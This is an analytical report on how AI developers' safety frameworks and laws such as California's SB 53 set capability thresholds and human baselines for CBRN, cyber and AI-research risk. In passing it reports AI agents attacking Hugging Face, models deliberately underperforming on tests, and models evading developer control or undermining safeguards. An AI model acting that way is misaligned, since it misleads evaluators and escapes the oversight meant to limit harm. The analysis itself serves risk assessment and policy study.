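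Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for CBRN weapons when it gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Amazon could test for this uplift with an ordinary control group, as it did in its study of 527 one-person teams. But the framework sets no fixed date for the comparison, and publicly available tools now include open-weight models. If these count, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time someone publishes a stronger one, even though attackers have become more capable.

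### Help to a named group

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known kind. Testing for CB-1 requires a control group with the same background.

In 2026, Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, and called the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish to reach the threshold.

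However, the two wordings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a team of competent scientists has a 2% chance of success alone, 8% with a model and 30% with a world-leading specialist. The model quadruples the team's chances, so there is a strong case that it significantly helps, but it is a poor replacement for the specialist.

Testing whether a model helps a team also requires a different experiment from testing whether it can replace a specialist. The first would compare teams with and without the model, and the second would compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. Very few such specialists exist, and hardly any could spend weeks in a trial, so in practice a developer has to rely on expert opinion.

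Readers also need to check which version of a policy a result refers to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.1, which defined the threshold for AI research more clearly. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updates to the thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons.

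The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "uplift levels". A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on more than a success rate, so a developer would need a risk model as well as a trial to apply this threshold.

### Tasks done without a person

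Most of OpenAI's "Critical" levels, which are above its High levels, don't depend on what people could do unaided. In cybersecurity, a model with the right tools reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

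On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to do so. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. In August it was still rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

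An absolute threshold suits delegated attacks in which the agent does all the work, because testers don't need to know how well a person would have done.

OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Testers also can't lawfully attack other people's critical systems, so they have to use simulations or software that they control. The condition "without human intervention" is stricter than the danger requires. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign spent only minutes approving a few decisions. A model that needs this little supervision isn't fully autonomous, but it would be almost as useful to a criminal as one that is.

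OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity partly avoids this problem. A model can reach it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI says it is concerned that automation could increase the number of attacks. Testers can check for this by measuring cost, speed and supervision time.

All these levels describe what a model can do. OpenAI addresses what a model might choose to do mainly through safeguards. Before a model at the High level in cybersecurity is used on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Staff can argue that such a model is safe on any of several grounds, none of which involves a human baseline: the model can't act alone, it reliably follows human values or instructions, people and other AI systems would catch it, or it lacks the access to do harm.

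The framework also has "research categories" for risks that OpenAI does not yet consider ready for formal thresholds. One covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, gain resources and commit crimes, whether on instruction or "at its own initiative". Another covers a model's ability and propensity to undermine safeguards. The risk of AI-initiated attacks depends partly on propensity, which uplift studies don't measure, but OpenAI hasn't set a rate at which it becomes unacceptable.

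### Conduct that would be a crime

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, comes closer to covering attacks that nobody ordered. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses a much higher bar for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the law, the incident has to involve a model doing at least one of these things:

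- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item compares the model with an imagined person to borrow definitions from criminal law, so it doesn't matter what that person could have achieved unaided. The law lists cyberattacks separately, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face needs no comparison with a human crime. However, the known damage at Hugging Face was far too small to count as a catastrophe.

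The comparison is harder to apply to theft. A person normally commits theft only if they intend to take what belongs to someone else. An agent might move money because it misread an instruction, and a person who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of theft. A court would have to decide whether the imagined person shares the agent's beliefs, and how to establish what the agent believed. In Anthropic's four incidents, for example, Claude had been told that its targets were simulated.

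The law also excludes risk from information that a model produces if the same information is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This resembles a comparison with public tools, except that other foundation models can't raise the baseline. But the exclusion depends on whether similar information is available elsewhere, while an uplift study measures how much better people perform with a model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices did far better on a virology test with models than with the internet alone, and that result would hold even if every answer had been on the web.

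It isn't clear how the exclusion applies to a plan that a model assembles from a hundred public facts if nothing like the whole plan is public. Courts may also struggle to decide whether a web page is a source other than a foundation model if a model wrote most of it. An agent's conduct is a simpler case, because the exclusion covers only information. It would not apply to an agent's break-in at a hospital, even if the agent used a well-known technique.

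Stelling and colleagues explain that the law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risk from models used only inside the company, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The law doesn't set the thresholds at which developers must act, and what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A framework's wording therefore has legal consequences, and a vague threshold is harder to violate than a precise one.

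### Hours of human work

People can also provide a scale of difficulty. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.86, chosen for illustration, the model would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks, 45% of 20-hour tasks and 17% of 100-hour tasks.

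This exercise uses the times people take as a scale for measuring the model itself, and nobody has to attempt a task both with and without a model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a similar scale for an early checkpoint before its threshold for AI research. The checkpoint was the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to the danger of a model that can do it. Twenty hours of searching for software flaws is much more useful to an attacker than 20 hours of routine data entry. Models are also better at some kinds of work than others, so a time horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to planning or deception.

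The scale has also reached its limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Testers need enough tasks that a model fails to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it completes nearly everything, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR would then have to pay skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks, or estimate how long they would take.

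For AI research, OpenAI's reference point is its own past. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024.

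Company records can show whether progress has sped up, but they can't easily show why. A company that has hired more people and bought many more chips since 2024 might work faster even if its models contributed nothing. Harder research problems could slow it down and hide the models' contribution. A control group of researchers without AI could separate these causes, though few companies would want to deny some of their staff their best tools for months.

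In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman, Brockman and OpenAI propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Such a limit would make human ability a ceiling for AI. The height of that ceiling would depend on whether "people" means one expert, a large organisation or all of humanity, and on whether those people can use AI themselves.

### Other models, and the world without deployment

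A developer can also compare a new model with the models that people already have. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, think this comparison can help judge the added risk of one release, but advise against using it alone. Developers can't withdraw open weights after publishing them, as they can with a model they host. If each release then becomes the baseline for the next, the total risk could grow exponentially.

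OpenAI combines a fixed reference point with a moving one. Its biology threshold always uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

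If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets the last condition. The main protection is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The European Union's AI Act also uses a moving reference point. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, the threshold rises, so a model could fall below it while being more dangerous than anything available two years earlier. The Act partly guards against this by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That figure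 stays the same until officials change it, and applying it doesn't require testing people or models.

The broadest comparison is with a world in which the developer does not deploy the model. It can account for rival products, attackers' other options and the model's value to defenders, but it leaves out harm that occurs before deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so deciding not to deploy it would not have prevented the attack. This kind of harm has to be compared with a world in which the company doesn't train the model or runs it under tighter control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reflects this concern by describing separate protections for research, internal use and public release, beginning with isolated test environments.

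### Which thresholds need a control group?

The part that people play in a test depends on the wording of the threshold:

| Reference point | Example | Part that people play |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | OpenAI's High level for biology, Amazon's "material uplift" | Control group |
| Help to a named group | Anthropic's CB-1 | Control group with the same background |
| Additional expected harm | Google DeepMind's uplift levels | Control group for the success rate, with a risk model for the rest |
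| Replacement of a specialist | Anthropic's CB-2 | Yardstick |
| Human working time | METR's time horizon | Yardstick |
| Past pace of research | OpenAI's levels for self-improvement | Yardstick |
| Conduct that would be a crime | California's Senate Bill 53 | Imagined person, as a legal yardstick |
| Task done without a person | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | None |
| Another model | The EU's "high-impact capabilities" | None |

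Some thresholds combine two reference points. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to equipment, it can carry out every step of making a dangerous biological agent without human help. Testing the first condition would require comparing experts with and without the model, while testing the second requires no control group. A model that gives experts no measured uplift could therefore still reach the Critical level.

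When a study with a control group is too expensive, a developer can also compare the model with a fixed reference point, such as an expert's score on a test. But this doesn't measure how much the model helps a person. A model that matches an expert on a test may add little for someone who already has access to an equally good model.

### The case for studying people

Many thresholds need no control group, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misuse research needs more human studies. Scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a general improvement as a safety improvement. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. A fixed set of questions can't show what happens when a person spends days with a model, asking for corrections and trying again.

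Companies recruit experts for some of their tests, but often only to grade a model's answers. The experts can judge whether an answer is correct or dangerous, but not what a novice would do with it, because no novice takes part in the test.

Vaccaro and colleagues also doubt that studies of useful work, such as medical decisions or writing, can fill the gap. A criminal may have to hide what they are doing and may get no clear sign of whether it is working. Safety researchers care about what a determined attacker could achieve, while studies of ordinary work usually measure how much an average user gains.

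Their proposal to test the AI system alone, as well as people with and without it, can help a developer choose a reference point. They define a synergy ratio as

S = (result of people with AI) / (the larger of the results of people alone and AI alone).

If S is above 1, people and the model achieve more together than either does alone. S was about 0.5 on Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, where the models alone scored about twice as high as novices who could consult them.

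If software can do the whole task and S is below 1, a threshold based on the novice's gain will understate the danger, because an attacker could let the model work alone. If S is above 1, or someone has to do physical work, a test of the model alone will miss part of the danger. Many tasks in biology are still of this second kind, which is the strongest reason to keep running human trials in that field.

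Cost is the main practical objection. New models appear faster than researchers can organise and analyse large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to predict the uplift of later models from their benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Here U is the risk ratio, or the equivalent ratio of scores, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. Developers would run new trials only as occasional checks or when the prediction exceeded a limit.

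There is too little data to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues' list of earlier studies contains only nine uplift ratios, which come from several tasks. With so few, researchers could find weights that fit past trials well but predict the next one badly. A formula fitted to chatbots that gave advice would also be a poor guide to agents that carry out the attack.

### How much is "material"?

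Even a well-run trial can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold if nobody has said how large the gain must be. OpenAI writes of "meaningful" assistance, Anthropic of models that "significantly" help and Amazon of "material" uplift, but their thresholds contain no figure for the increase. All twelve developers whom Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

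Some parts of the company frameworks do use numbers. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, and Amazon later adopted a 10% rule for its own study. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set its cyberattack threshold at a reduction in cost or resources by a factor of ten or more, but the September version replaced that number with "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm.

Raman and colleagues try to make "substantial" more precise by defining it as greater than detectable. Whether an effect counts as substantial then depends on the size of the study. Suppose 5% of the control group succeeds. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, researchers need about 80 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10%, they need about 720. A doubling could therefore be substantial in the larger study and go undetected in the smaller one. Researchers also need a number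 for "substantial" to decide how many people to recruit.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that regulators set explicit limits, such as a ratio above which a review becomes mandatory. Their own list of studies shows that a single limit would be hard to apply fairly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon, 1.5 in another, and 1.32 on a task about reconstructing a virus. A limit of 2 would have triggered a review after only the first of these results. The limit of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example would have triggered none, since the highest ratio on their list is 2.5.

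A limit should also depend on how much harm there would be without the model. If B is the expected harm without it, A is the most additional harm that society will accept, and the model changes only the success rate, then

B × (U − 1) ≤ A, so U ≤ 1 + A / B.

Suppose society would accept five additional expected deaths a year. If attacks of this kind already cause ten deaths a year on average, the limit is 1.5 times the current level. If they cause one, the limit is 6 times the current level. The same ratio can therefore be tolerable for a rare kind of attack and unacceptable for a common one. If the current expected number of deaths is zero, the limit has to be an amount of harm instead of a ratio.

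A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Raman and colleagues describe two options. The first rule requires the average estimate to be below the threshold, and the second requires the upper end of its margin of error to be below it. For the core laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the threshold were 5, the models would pass under both rules. If it were 2, they would pass only under the first, and Raman and colleagues would want a larger study because the range includes the threshold.

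Raman and colleagues also advise setting thresholds well below the point of serious danger, for example halfway to the level of a human expert for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. The margin allows for tests that miss some of what a model can do. But "halfway" has to be measured on some scale, and test scores may be a poor one. A model that answers half as many questions as an expert may be much less than half as useful to an attacker, or it may already supply the one answer the attacker was missing.
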